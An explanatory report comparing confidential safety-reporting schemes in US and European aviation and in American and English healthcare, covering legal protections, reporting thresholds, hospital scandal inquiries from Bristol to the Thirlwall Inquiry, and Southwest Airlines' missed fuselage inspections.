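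Neither side offered evidence about how candid pilots are after an accident. The auditors answered with what pilots ought to do, but confidential reporting exists because people don't always do it. But the auditors were right that accident investigators have much more evidence than one person's report. The FAA said it would consult the NTSB, and it appears to have kept its position, since its 2020 guidance still has no exclusion for accidents.

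Accidents should be taken out of a confidential channel because investigators have to know who was flying. That is a much weaker reason to withhold the waiver from a pilot who would have received one if the same mistake had not caused an accident. Europe separates the two decisions. Investigators publish their findings about a crash, and the pilot's own report stays protected.

Under the American rule, losing the waiver doesn't automatically bring a penalty, because the FAA also considers whether the violation was deliberate and whether the pilot should have foreseen the danger. An investigation can also shift blame from the pilot to others. In El Paso, the NTSB found that the airline's poor training of contract mechanics and the airport's failure to tell people about its ban on such engine runs had contributed to the death. FAA investigators recommended a $55,000 penalty for the airline,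 while the pilots received warning letters.

### When the shortcut is routine

Excluding reports by conduct avoids the problem of luck, but someone has to judge what the reporter was thinking. Suppose the second captain skipped the checklist because everyone at his base does, and the timetable leaves no time for it. The airline badly needs to know that. But he knew the rules required the checklist, so an ASAP committee would have to exclude a report in which he admitted skipping it knowingly. He would do better to write that he forgot, at least if nobody could prove otherwise.

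Some pilot committees had trouble interpreting the old wording, "intentional disregard for safety". In the FAA's annual reviews, two of 10 committees reported this problem in the 2005 fiscal year, two of 12 in 2006 and two of four in 2007. These samples are tiny, but the El Paso case shows the same difficulty, since the inspector who complained saw intentional disregard where the committee saw none.

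The ASRS wording has its own problem, because conduct can be neither deliberate nor inadvertent. Shackelford's *Proving Inadvertence to Support an ASRP Waiver of Sanction*, an article by a law firm, describes a case in which the NTSB, which also hears appeals against FAA penalties, upheld a finding that a pilot's conduct was neither, so the pilot did not meet the condition for a waiver.

In 2020 the FAA responded to the confusion over ASAP by defining its terms. That should reduce arguments about their meaning, but the new test is probably stricter, because people can knowingly break a rule without disregarding safety if they believe the rule doesn't affect it. A committee that includes an employee representative may at least know what normally happens at the base. It may also be too sympathetic. The FAA's own member of the El Paso committee, for example, was a former pilot for the airline.

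Strictness can also drive reporters away. Delta's pilots left the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) in December 2006 because the airline was ordering extra measures, such as flight tests, for pilots who had reported. They did not return until January 2009.

The European test is more lenient toward the captain who did what everyone else did. The threshold for losing protection, "manifest, severe and serious disregard", is high, and the regulation's definition of just culture compares people's actions with their training and experience. But the wording is so vague that he could not be sure before reporting that he would keep his protection.

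The ASRS approach looks best for learning about routine shortcuts. The captain can admit that he skipped the checklist on purpose, and NASA can warn airlines about the practice without revealing who he is. But nobody will hold him to account unless the FAA hears from someone else that he skipped it.

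## How does medicine separate serious harm from near misses?

NASA's reporting scheme for pilots excludes certain events, but under American federal law on medical errors, confidentiality depends mostly on the type of document rather than the severity of the harm. One botched operation can produce a form that the patient's lawyer may read and an analysis that the lawyer may not, and the same rules apply if the patient dies. Duties to report serious harm come largely from the states, so a hospital has to work out which law covers each document. England collects reports of serious and minor events in the same national system and reserves its strongest confidentiality protections for a small number of investigations.

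### What the Patient Safety Act protects

The Institute of Medicine had asked for legal protection for voluntary reports, and Congress provided it in the *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005*. Hospitals and other providers can choose to send information about errors to patient safety organisations, which analyse reports from many providers and send back advice.

The Act protects "patient safety work product". Data, reports, analyses and statements can qualify in three ways:

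- A provider prepared them for a patient safety organisation and reported them to it.
- A patient safety organisation developed them for its own safety work.
- They reveal the deliberations or analysis of a "patient safety evaluation system", meaning a provider's process for collecting and analysing information to report.

Medical records, bills and other original records never qualify. Information that exists separately from the evaluation system doesn't qualify either, even if someone sends a copy to a patient safety organisation.

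Work product is privileged, so it stays out of lawsuits, licensing hearings and freedom of information requests. It is also confidential, so the people who hold it may not pass it on. The original Act set a penalty of up to $10,000 for each knowing or reckless disclosure that identified a provider, patient or reporter.

Two exceptions concern crime. A judge may allow work product into a criminal case after reading it privately and finding that it contains evidence of a criminal act, matters to the case and isn't reasonably available elsewhere. The Act also allows, but does not require, people who hold work product to give it to the police if they reasonably believe the police need it to enforce the criminal law. Other exceptions allow disclosure when every provider identified in the material agrees, when a hospital informs its accreditor, and when the material no longer identifies anyone.

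Staff benefit less from this than the hospital does. An employer may not fire or demote someone for reporting in good faith. But under the federal rule that Judge Brasher quoted in *In re BayCare Medical Group* (2024), a hospital may use work product internally for any purpose, including discipline. A nurse who reports her own mistake might therefore still lose her job for the mistake itself. European aviation law generally stops an airline from using a pilot's report to discipline the pilot.

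### The argument over records that a state requires

The Act leaves state reporting duties in place. By 2016 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) suspected that some providers were using the Act to avoid them. Some appeared to keep a legally required record only inside the protected system and then refuse to release it. Others appeared to keep the record outside the system at first, then put a copy inside, destroy the original and claim protection for the copy.

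HHS guidance, also titled *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005* (2016), rejected both methods. A record that a government health authority requires has no federal protection, wherever the hospital keeps it. A duplicate inside the protected system is protected only while the hospital keeps the original outside. Any further analysis the hospital chooses to do inside the system is protected, even if it draws on the required form. A hospital that isn't sure what it will need can put information in the protected system first and remove it later, as long as it hasn't yet reported the information and it documents the removal.

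Florida's courts were already hearing disputes over this boundary. In 2004 more than 80% of the state's voters had approved a constitutional right for patients to see records of any "adverse medical incident". The definition includes mistakes that could have caused injury, so it covers near misses as well as harm.

Jean Charles Jr. sued Southern Baptist Hospital on behalf of his sister Marie, who he said had suffered a severe neurological injury through the hospital's negligence. He asked for its records of adverse incidents, including those involving other patients, for the three years before her care. The hospital handed over its reports to the state and two internal occurrence reports about Marie. It withheld its other occurrence reports, arguing that they were in its protected system. An appeal court agreed, but the Florida Supreme Court reversed the decision in *Charles v. Southern Baptist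 Hospital of Florida, Inc.* (2017). Justice Pariente wrote that the reports were never work product because Florida law required hospitals to create and keep them. Otherwise, hospitals could decide what patients might see by choosing where to file reports.

Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida (2017) asked the US Supreme Court whether a state could override Congress's definition in this way. The court declined to hear the case that October, according to Baker Donelson's *Peer Review Not Protected*.

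Lawyers in a Kentucky case argued in a *Supplemental Brief* (2016) that the HHS guidance had rewritten the privilege and would drive hospitals away, because few providers would risk litigation for a voluntary programme. They had a point about the rewriting, since HHS acknowledged changing its position on copies whose originals were missing, but the change has little effect on a hospital that keeps its originals. Vague state rules are a bigger problem, because a hospital may not know which records a state requires until a court rules.

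Marietta Jones broke her hip on the way to a Kentucky hospital bathroom in 2022. She couldn't remember the fall, and her medical record did not explain it. The hospital had an eight-page incident report, written the same day, and a 40-page root cause analysis, which is a study of why an event happened and how to prevent another. State regulations were vague, requiring only "effective procedures for tracking incidents", but the hospital's own policy for falls required nurses to file a report before the end of the shift. In *Marietta Gelanie Jones v. William Anthony Kitchen* (2025), the Kentucky Supreme Court held that this was enough to put the incident report outside federal protection. The whole root cause analysis stayed protected, including its facts.

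The result seems sensible, because Jones gets an account of her fall and the hospital can still criticise itself in private. But it also means a nurse writing an incident report in Kentucky should assume a lawyer may read it.

Hospitals can reduce the risk of having to hand over confidential safety files by keeping two sets of records. BayCare, a Florida hospital group, dismissed the surgeon Tara Loux after she made surgical errors. She sued for discrimination and sought its files on doctors who had also made errors but kept their jobs. A trial judge ordered BayCare to produce the files because it used them for more than reporting to a patient safety organisation. A federal appeals court found that the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act does not require files to be used solely for that purpose, and BayCare had written separate documents for the state. The trial judge then read the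 files privately and ruled that Loux could not have them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Doctor Denied Access to Hospital's Patient Safety Data* (2024).

Twenty years after the Act, the uncertainty still makes some hospitals reluctant to share data for national learning, according to *The Patient Safety Organization Program*, a review by the HHS Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG). The review concluded that the programme had helped some hospitals but had fallen short nationally.

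### Minnesota names the hospital

HHS noted that hospitals find it easier to separate their records when a legal duty is specific. Under Minnesota's fairly specific law, hospitals and outpatient surgery centres must report 29 kinds of event, according to the Minnesota Medical Association's *Adverse Health Events Increase Slightly in Latest MDH Numbers*. The list includes surgery on the wrong body part, objects left inside patients, serious pressure ulcers, and falls and medication errors that cause death or serious injury. Surgery on the wrong body part must be reported even if the patient recovers fully, and none of these events has to involve negligence to be reportable.

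Section 144.7065 of the state's statutes requires a facility to report the event within 15 working days of discovering it. The report names the facility but not the staff or the patient. The facility must also carry out a root cause analysis and send the state its findings and a plan of correction within 60 days of the event. If it decides not to act on the findings, it must explain why.

Even this list needs interpreting, and the hospitals that must report under it help to interpret it. With the state health department's support, a committee of the Minnesota Hospital Association wrote *Recommendations and Guidance for Application of the Adverse Health Event Definitions* (2026) to make reporting more consistent.

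The state publishes a yearly report and lets anyone look up a facility on its website. The Mayo Clinic Health System in Mankato, for instance, reported 15 events and no deaths in the year to 6 October 2024, according to the Mankato Free Press.

The statewide total fell from 624 that year to 589 in the next 12 months, according to the Minnesota Department of Health's *Adverse Health Events Chartbook* (2026). Its 2025 figures include 26 deaths (11 from falls and six from medication errors) and 309 serious injuries (116 from falls). Surgery or another procedure on the wrong body part led to one death and six serious injuries.

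Minnesota hospitals reported about 350 adverse health events a year before and during the pandemic, according to FOX 9's *MDH says patient safety improving in Minnesota hospitals despite adverse health events*. The Minnesota Department of Health has argued that safety is improving despite these events. Totals like these can't show whether it is, because they rise both when hospitals harm more patients and when hospitals get better at noticing harm.

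### England's channels

England relies on one main database for learning, with separate legal duties to inform the regulator and the patient. National Health Service (NHS) staff record incidents and near misses in this database, called Learn from Patient Safety Events. NHS England, which runs it, looks for hazards that a single hospital could not see and issues national alerts.

Hospitals must tell the regulator, the Care Quality Commission (CQC), without delay about deaths that a patient's illness does not explain and about certain serious injuries, including those that cause lasting impairment. NHS trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals, can do this through the national service, while private hospitals notify the CQC directly. As in European aviation, the regulator sees both mandatory and voluntary reports.

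The patient has a separate right to hear what happened. The statutory duty of candour, in force for NHS bodies since November 2014, applies when an unintended or unexpected incident appears to have caused, or could still cause, death or at least moderate harm. "Moderate" covers significant but temporary harm that requires extra treatment, such as an unplanned return to surgery. Staff must tell the patient or family in person as soon as reasonably practicable, give a true account of the known facts, apologise, and follow up in writing. Failing to notify them is a criminal offence. The duty falls on the organisation, so a hospital can't meet it by leaving disclosure to an individual nurse.

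The protected "safe space" belongs to the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which began work in October 2023 under the Health and Care Act 2022. HSSIB chooses incidents with wider implications for safety, can compel people to give evidence, and publishes reports that do not assign blame. It may not disclose unpublished material that it holds for an investigation, except in limited circumstances:

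- HSSIB may disclose material when its investigation requires it, including facts that belong in the published report.
- Its chief investigator may disclose what is necessary to deal with a serious and continuing risk to safety, but only to someone who can deal with it.
- Prosecutors may use material to enforce the investigation rules themselves, for example against someone who gave HSSIB false information.
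- The High Court may order disclosure if the interests of justice outweigh the harm to safety and the risk that people will stop talking to investigators.

Police, coroners and bereaved families normally need that court order. The American exception for criminal cases does not require a judge to weigh the effect on future reporting. The original medical records are not protected in either country, so a family's lawyer can still seek them from the hospital.

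In July 2025 a government-commissioned review by Penny Dash recommended moving HSSIB's work into the CQC. The legal protection could survive, but staff would be confiding in part of the body that regulates their employer, much as pilots had to when the FAA ran ASRS.

### A wrong knee and a near miss

Suppose a surgeon operates on a woman's left knee when she had agreed to surgery on her right. Staff realise the mistake in the recovery room.

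A Minnesota hospital has 15 working days to report the event to the state. If the operation took place in January 2026, the event would appear in the hospital's public figures in 2027, because the Minnesota Department of Health now reports by calendar year. Kentucky's court protected a root cause analysis that a hospital had prepared for a patient safety organisation. Minnesota, however, requires the analysis, so under HHS's interpretation the federal Act does not protect it, and the hospital has to rely on state law to keep it private. The Act gives the woman no right to an explanation.

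An English trust would record the operation in the national service. It would almost certainly owe her an explanation and an apology, because she now needs further treatment. The CQC would have to be told if, for instance, her knee suffered lasting damage. Surgery on the wrong site is also a "never event", one of a set of errors that NHS England considers preventable. It has published counts of these errors by named trust.

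Suppose a nurse compares the consent form with the mark on the patient's leg and stops the surgeon before the first cut. Minnesota's list does not cover this. The hospital may report it to a patient safety organisation, which could warn others, or it may do nothing. In England the nurse's report goes to the same national service as a report of the botched operation would, but it triggers neither the duty of candour nor a separate notification to the CQC, and in both countries the patient may never know about the near miss.

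The boundary is less clear if an anaesthetist has already numbed the wrong leg with an injection. Minnesota's definition includes any "invasive procedure" on the wrong body part, so the hospital would probably have to report the injection even though the surgeon never made a cut.

### How much harm the systems capture

All these rules depend on someone at the hospital recognising the event. To test whether American hospitals do, HHS OIG reviewed the medical records of 770 patients discharged in October 2018 and covered by Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. It found 299 harm events and asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting or other surveillance systems had captured them. The hospitals gave answers about 266 of the events.

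Hospitals missed 49% of the patient harm events that HHS OIG examined, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. They had definitely captured only 94 events, or 35%, and HHS OIG couldn't tell whether they had captured the other 16%. The 35% is still better than the 14% that HHS OIG estimated in its 2012 study, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*.

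According to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm. For another 18%, recording such events was not standard practice. Hospitals often used narrow definitions of harm, and some regarded a known complication as part of the treatment.

Hospitals were also no more likely to record severe harm than temporary harm. This is a problem for the Institute of Medicine's plan, which assumed that deaths and serious injuries were easy to identify. Surgery on the wrong knee is easy to identify, but when a very sick patient dies after a delay in treatment, the death can look like the natural course of the illness.

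Hospitals did not always report the harm events they captured. *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (Maxwell, 2025) compared the 94 captured events with the reporting rules of the states and of the federal agency that runs Medicare. The rules covered 15 of the events, and hospitals had reported five.

| Reporting duty | Captured events it covered | Events reported |
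|---|---|---|
| Federal rules on infections | 9 | 4 |
| State rules | 8 | 1 |
| Either or both | 15 | 5 |

Two events came under both sets of rules. The seven events that hospitals had not reported to states included two that contributed to deaths and two that caused permanent harm. One of the patients who died had waited five days for surgery on dying intestinal tissue.

These numbers are too small to show that American hospitals report exactly one in eight of the events that states require them to report. Maxwell counted "don't know" as not reported, and the hospitals answered in 2023 about events from 2018, by which time some staff had presumably left. But the comparison covered only events that hospitals had already captured, so it leaves out any reportable events they missed. It also leaves out reports to patient safety organisations, because the 2005 Act protects that information, so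 even government inspectors could not count how much of this harm had reached the confidential channel.

A threshold that relies on self-reporting can miss serious harm because staff must first notice the event and regard it as harm. Clearer definitions would have helped with some of the unreported cases. One hospital did not report an infection because it thought the patient had arrived with it, but HHS OIG's reviewers found that it had developed more than three days after admission. Bigger fines for failing to report would do little about events that nobody at the hospital recognises as harm. To find those events, someone has to read a sample of records without waiting for a report, as the OIG reviewers did.

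HHS OIG recommended that the inspectors who check hospitals for Medicare prioritize the existing rule that hospitals must track and reduce harm. The agency that runs Medicare neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation, and HHS OIG closed it as unimplemented in November 2025.

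## How did hospitals with internal reporting systems hide serious harm?

American hospitals often failed to record harm because staff didn't see it as harm. In England's worst hospital scandals, someone usually recognised the harm and told a person who could have acted. Public inquiries have used letters, minutes and testimony to trace what happened to those warnings. None of these hospitals relied on a scheme like NASA's, and the secrecy mostly protected the hospitals themselves.

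### Bristol

*Learning from Bristol* (2001) is the report of the inquiry, chaired by Ian Kennedy, into children's heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary from 1984 to 1995. It concluded that between 1991 and 1995, 30 to 35 more babies under one died after open-heart surgery there than would have died in a typical English unit. Statisticians got this figure by comparing death rates at Bristol and other units, so it can't show which babies would have lived elsewhere. Clinical experts also read the records of a sample of 80 children. The inquiry estimated from these that about a third of all the children who had open-heart surgery at Bristol received less than adequate care.

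Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist, arrived in 1988 and soon became worried about how many babies were dying. In 1990 he wrote to the chief executive, John Roylance, who was a doctor himself but thought clinicians should sort out clinical results. James Wisheart, the senior surgeon, was also the medical director for part of the period, so he was the proper person to hear a complaint about his own operations. Bolsin collected figures with a colleague, and in July 1994 he handed some to Peter Doyle, a doctor at the Department of Health, who filed the envelope without reading it.

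Kennedy described Bristol as "awash with data". The surgeons knew their own results and sent them to a national register, which published only national totals. So Bristol could see that its results were worse than average, but outsiders could not. Nobody was checking quality. The body that funded Bristol as a specialist centre assumed that the Royal College of Surgeons or the hospital was doing it, and the college assumed that the funder or the hospital was.

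On 11 January 1995, staff met to discuss whether the surgeon Janardan Dhasmana should operate the next day on Joshua Loveday, a toddler who needed a procedure with a poor record at Bristol. Only Bolsin objected. Nobody told Joshua's parents about the meeting, and Joshua died during the operation.

The hospital then called in outside experts, and journalists reported the death rates. Parents complained to the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors. In 1998 it found Wisheart, Dhasmana and Roylance guilty of serious professional misconduct. The parents had also campaigned for a public inquiry, and the government announced one that year.

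### Mid Staffordshire

Robert Francis's 2013 public inquiry report covers Stafford Hospital, run by the Mid Staffordshire trust, from January 2005 to March 2009. Patients lay in soiled sheets and could not reach their water. Receptionists in the emergency department made the first assessment of who needed urgent care.

Nobody has a reliable count of the deaths. Newspapers reported that between 400 and 1,200 more patients had died than predicted for similar patients. In an earlier report, in 2010, Francis warned that comparing actual and predicted deaths could not show how many deaths poor care had caused. Much of the evidence of harm comes from the more than 900 patients and relatives who contacted that first inquiry.

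Staff had reported the problems. Helene Donnelly, a nurse in the emergency department, repeatedly filed reports about short staffing. She also told managers that senior nurses were making staff falsify waiting times to meet a government target. Colleagues threatened her for it. In 2007 the Royal College of Surgeons called the surgical department "dysfunctional", and its reviewers found serious problems again in 2009.

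The trust also withheld some information from people entitled to it. John Moore-Robinson, aged 20, died of a ruptured spleen in 2006 after the emergency department had sent him home with supposedly bruised ribs. Ivan Phair, a consultant in the department, wrote in a report that Moore-Robinson's care had probably been negligent. The trust's legal department, worried about publicity, did not give the report to the coroner, the official who investigates unexplained deaths.

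The hospital's death rate, however, was public. In April 2007 Dr Foster, a health data company, published figures showing that Stafford had 27% more deaths than expected in 2005–06. Managers blamed the way staff recorded diagnoses, and the regional health authority commissioned academics to examine the method. The Healthcare Commission, then the quality regulator, relied heavily on trusts' own declarations that they met its standards. Another regulator, Monitor, gave the trust greater independence in February 2008, weeks before the Healthcare Commission opened the investigation that exposed its poor care.

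Statistical alerts about particular groups of patients helped prompt that investigation, as did Julie Bailey, whose mother had died in the hospital in November 2007. She founded a campaign group, Cure the NHS, which collected other families' accounts and pressed for a full public inquiry until ministers agreed to one in 2010.

### Shrewsbury and Telford

Donna Ockenden, a midwife, led the review of maternity care at the Shrewsbury and Telford trust. Her final report, in March 2022, examined 1,592 clinical incidents involving 1,486 families, mostly between 2000 and 2019. Teams of clinicians read the records and graded the care against the standards of the time. The second-worst grade meant that different care might have changed the outcome, and the worst meant that it could reasonably have been expected to change it. The reviewers gave one of these two grades in the cases of 201 babies who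 died, 131 of them stillborn, and nine of the 12 mothers whose deaths they considered.

The trust had an incident reporting system, and national rules required formal investigations of serious incidents, with outside bodies able to see those investigations. But the maternity department often used its own process instead, the "High Risk Case Review". Ockenden found that the department had inappropriately downgraded serious incidents this way, apparently to avoid external scrutiny. Many deaths were never investigated. When the department did investigate, it often missed its own failings, and some mothers were blamed.

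Outsiders saw little cause for concern. In 2013, a review for the local bodies that paid for the care concluded that the maternity service was safe and of good quality. The trust's low caesarean rate also looked like an achievement, but Ockenden found that some women and babies had suffered because staff were reluctant to perform caesareans.

Two couples made the matter public. Rhiannon Davies and Richard Stanton had lost their daughter Kate in 2009, and Kayleigh and Colin Griffiths had lost their daughter Pippa in 2016. They searched for similar cases and persuaded the health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, to order a review in 2017, which began with 23 cases. Even in this review, some staff withdrew their evidence shortly before publication because they feared being identified.

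### Three more reports in 2026

Ockenden's next review, of maternity care at Nottingham University Hospitals, came out on 24 June 2026 and was the largest in NHS history. NHS England had commissioned it in 2022 to replace a regional review that the families no longer trusted. Nearly 2,500 families had come forward by May 2025. Coates-Walker and Mills (2026), in *The Nottingham Ockenden report (2026)*, credit a small group of bereaved families with bringing about the review.

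Jack and Sarah Hawkins, who both worked for the trust, were among them. Their daughter Harriet was stillborn in 2016, and the trust first told them that an infection had killed her. An outside investigation later found that her death was almost certainly preventable.

Poor care harmed or killed more than 500 mothers and babies at Nottingham between 2012 and 2025, according to NTB's *Gransking avdekket over 150 spedbarnsdødsfall ved britisk sykehus*. The review counted the deaths of at least 156 babies, 94 of them stillborn, and six mothers. Compensation had already reached £117 million when the report appeared, according to Santos (2026) in *Escándalo de maternidad en el Servicio Nacional de Salud británico*, so the NHS's lawyers, at least, presumably knew about much of this harm before the public did.

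The national maternity and neonatal investigation, led by Valerie Amos, had also published its final report by the end of June. According to the charity Baby Lifeline, it found that services too often failed to listen to or believe women and families, and that the problems were systemic rather than confined to particular organisations. The journalist Hannah Barnes (2026) criticised the review in *The Amos review tells us nothing we did not already know*. The government responded to the review by announcing a Maternity and Neonatal Commissioner.

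The Thirlwall Inquiry, which reported on 15 September, examined the Countess of Chester Hospital, where the courts found that the nurse Lucy Letby murdered seven babies and tried to murder seven more in 2015 and 2016. Doctors raised the possibility of deliberate harm early, but managers did not use the hospital's safeguarding procedures and repeatedly failed to refer the matter to the police, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Government response to the Thirlwall Inquiry* (2026). The hospital also withheld information from parents for years and shared information about their babies with outside experts without asking them.

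The inquiry thought three babies might have survived if the hospital had acted on the concerns, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Ministers vow sweeping NHS changes after ‘devastating’ report on Lucy Letby hospital* (2026). It criticised the chief executive, medical director and nursing director for protecting the hospital's reputation. In *The strange omission in the Thirwall inquiry report*, Ham (2026) argues that the inquiry was too lenient with the rest of the board.

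Lowden (2026) reports in *Thirlwall Inquiry* that Thirlwall also criticised the NHS's "no blame" culture. This criticism is a problem for anyone who wants hospitals to copy aviation, because a system that assumes each report describes an honest mistake has no obvious place for a doctor's suspicion that a colleague is killing patients. European aviation law withdraws protection for wilful misconduct, but that exception only helps if somebody considers that the harm may have been deliberate.

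### Which failures would publicity have cured?

The same few mechanisms recur in these cases, and publicity would have helped with some much more than with others.

| How the harm stayed hidden | Example | Would publicity have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff graded events below the threshold | Shrewsbury's High Risk Case Reviews | Not much, because published totals would have left these cases out |
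| People reviewed their own unit | Shrewsbury's maternity department investigating its own deaths | Partly, if outsiders could have read the reviews |
| Warnings stopped at management | Doctors' suspicions at Chester | Telling the police and parents would have helped more than telling everyone |
| Regulators trusted paperwork | Stafford's declarations that it met standards | Not by itself, because the death rate was already public |
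| Hospitals excluded families | Phair's report on John Moore-Robinson | Yes, and giving it to the coroner would probably have been enough |

Secrecy did damage. If the heart surgery register had named its hospitals, a parent or a referring doctor could have asked why Bristol's results were so poor, and some might have chosen another hospital. (Whether publishing surgical results improves care or encourages surgeons to avoid risky patients is a separate dispute.) John Moore-Robinson's family didn't know that a consultant at the hospital disagreed with an account of his death, so they could not challenge it.

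But much of the delay came after the facts had reached someone with the power to act. Roylance had Bolsin's letter more than four years before Joshua Loveday's operation. A satirical magazine drew attention to Bristol's death rates in 1992, but the operations continued. Stafford is an even better example, because anyone could look up its death rate in 2007 and the trust disputed the number. Publishing figures puts pressure on a hospital only if someone believes them and can make the hospital respond.

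The Shrewsbury cases needed a different remedy. Someone from outside the hospital had to re-read the records, because the hospital's own count was wrong and publishing it would have given false reassurance.

The hospitals had too much confidentiality, but that is not much of an argument against protecting the people who report, who needed more than they got. Bolsin eventually moved to Australia after finding he had little future in Bristol, Donnelly faced threats, and the Shrewsbury witnesses withdrew because they feared exposure.

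### What the inquiries proposed and what became law

Kennedy's 198 recommendations in 2001 included a national system for reporting serious events, with a confidential route for staff. Staff who reported an event within 48 hours would be immune from discipline by their employer unless they had committed a crime, and those who failed to report could be disciplined. He also wanted to abolish negligence lawsuits in their existing form, because he thought fear of being sued discouraged openness. The NHS began introducing a national reporting system in 2003, but Parliament did not enact the immunity or abolish negligence suits.

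Kennedy had also said that everyone working in the NHS owed patients a duty of candour, but hospitals had no such duty in law until 2014, after Francis had asked for it again. Parliament also made it an offence for health care providers to supply certain false or misleading information, and a separate offence to wilfully neglect or ill-treat a patient. Francis wanted criminal liability for individual staff who deliberately obstructed candour, but the government left them to their professional regulators. After a second Francis review, in 2015, trusts had to appoint "Freedom to Speak Up" guardians so that staff could raise concerns outside their line of management. But the guardians usually work for the same trust, so its chief executive can still ignore the problems they raise.

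In maternity care, the most useful changes took investigations away from the units involved. Since 2018 a national programme, now hosted by the Care Quality Commission, has investigated certain deaths and severe brain injuries among babies born at term, and some deaths of mothers. Ockenden's interim report in 2020 also called for clinicians from outside the trust to give an opinion on the most serious cases. These measures would have caught some of Shrewsbury's downgraded deaths. They don't help with events outside the programme's criteria, which hospitals still classify for themselves.

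The Thirlwall Inquiry's 17 recommendations go further into how hospitals are managed. Its *Chapter 45* would require trust boards to be monitoring all deaths of babies and children by 31 March 2027. Every neonatal unit would name someone to enter its data at least weekly and report to the board every six months, or immediately if the data required action.

By the same date, NHS England would issue a one-page protocol for managers who hear that a colleague may have deliberately harmed a patient. They would have to act immediately on any concern raised in good faith, even if they did not believe it or the person raising it was unsure. They could drop a concern only if it was obviously irrational or malicious, and they would have to record that judgement. This is a sensible response to Chester, since managers could no longer dismiss a concern out of loyalty or disbelief. It would also put some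 innocent nurses under investigation. The government said in September that it would consider the whole report before responding in full.

The Public Office (Accountability) Bill would affect these cases more than any other law. It is known as the Hillsborough Law after the 1989 football stadium disaster in which 97 people died and the police covered up their mistakes. The House of Commons passed it unanimously on 14 July 2026. Lawless (2026), in *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*, expected the House of Lords to approve it within weeks, but it was still a bill on 29 October, when PoliticsHome published *The Hillsborough Law is not being scrutinsed enough* (2026).

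The bill would create a duty of candour and assistance for public authorities and officials in inquiries, inquests and similar investigations. It would also require codes of conduct and make it a crime to breach the duty or mislead the public, according to Liverpool FC's *Hillsborough Law legislation passed in House of Commons* (2026). A trust lawyer who withheld a report like Phair's from a coroner would therefore face a much greater personal risk. However, the main duty starts only once there is an investigation, and at Shrewsbury it was hard to get one.

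A new law may also achieve less than its supporters hope. The Department of Health and Social Care (2025) acknowledged in its closing submission to the Thirlwall Inquiry that governments have accepted many inquiry recommendations without achieving the change they expected. More than 20 years after Bristol, bereaved families in Nottingham still had to organise their own campaigns.

### Do inquiries just pick failures and judge them with hindsight?

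Inquiries can show how reporting failed at particular hospitals, but not how often it fails or how likely a hospital with defensive managers and weak incident reviews is to harm people. Governments set up inquiries into hospitals where something has gone badly wrong, not into those that may have had the same weaknesses without a disaster. Nobody counts the warnings that managers ignored and that turned out to be mistaken, either.

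This objection applies less to Bristol than to the others, because the inquiry compared Bristol's results with those of other units over the same years. The American review of Medicare patients didn't choose hospitals for their scandals and still found widespread under-reporting, so the problem is unlikely to be limited to a few bad English trusts, though the review doesn't show that deliberate concealment is common.

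Hindsight is harder to correct for. *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (Caplan, Posner and Cheney, 1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to judge cases that were identical except for how badly the patient was hurt. When the injury was permanent instead of temporary, the share who rated the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points. Ockenden's reviewers knew which babies had died, so they may have judged the care too harshly, even though they used the standards of the time. Their count of 201 could therefore be too high, although it could also be too low because it includes only the cases that reached the review.

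Hindsight matters much less for the question of who knew what. Bolsin's letter arrived in 1990 regardless of how people judge the surgery now, and the trust's lawyers knew what Phair had written when they withheld it from the coroner.

The objection is most serious in the Chester case. The senior managers' barrister denied that they had suppressed concerns or put the trust's reputation first, and asked why the doctors who suspected a crime had not gone to the police (Thirlwall Inquiry's *Transcript of Legal representatives of Core Participants Opening Statements* (2024)). The managers had also sought outside advice. According to Private Eye, a review of 17 cases found significant shortcomings in the care of 14, and a barrister told the board in April 2017 that he saw "no evidence of a crime". Letby's convictions remain in dispute, and one parliamentary critic quoted by Westminster Brief complained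 that every question before the inquiry assumed her guilt.

If the convictions are overturned, the finding that calling the police sooner would have saved babies will be much harder to defend. But the managers had a review describing poor care in 14 cases, and the parents of those babies had a right to know about it whether or not anyone had committed a crime.

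## Has confidentiality shielded misconduct or known danger in aviation?

Aviation's reporting programmes, which hospital reformers often hold up as a model, have gone wrong too. In 2007, an FAA inspector used one to spare Southwest Airlines a penalty while the airline kept breaking a safety rule. That year NASA also refused to release a survey of pilots, partly because the results might shake public confidence in airlines. Secrecy mattered less in the 2025 collision over Washington, because the FAA already had years of data on close calls there and didn't act on them.

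### Southwest's uninspected aircraft

ASRS and ASAP protect individual employees, with the exclusions described earlier, while the FAA's Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program protects companies. An airline that discovers it has broken a rule can report itself, and if the FAA accepts the report, the airline pays no penalty. To qualify, the airline must have a comprehensive fix for the underlying problem.

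The rule that Southwest broke required airlines to check the fuselages of older Boeing 737s for cracks every 4,500 flights. The FAA introduced it after a 1988 accident in which an Aloha Airlines 737 lost a large piece of its fuselage at 24,000 feet and one person died.

Southwest said it discovered on 14 March 2007 that it had missed these checks, and it told the FAA's principal maintenance inspector for the airline the next day, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008). The inspector should have made Southwest ground the 46 affected aircraft, but instead encouraged the airline to file a voluntary disclosure. The FAA accepted the disclosure on 19 March.

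Southwest stated in its disclosure that it was now complying, which would mean it had inspected or grounded every aircraft. But in the eight days after it first told the FAA, it flew the uninspected aircraft on 1,451 flights with about 145,000 passengers. Several landed repeatedly at airports where mechanics could have done the checks. When Southwest finally inspected the aircraft, it found cracks in five.

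One inspector could allow this because the programme let the same person accept a disclosure and close it without a manager's review. The Southwest manager in charge of the airline's disclosures had previously worked for that inspector at the FAA, and had moved from the FAA to Southwest in two weeks. Southwest violated four safety directives a total of eight times between December 2006 and the auditors' review in 2008, and the FAA repeatedly accepted its disclosures without making sure that the airline had fixed the cause.

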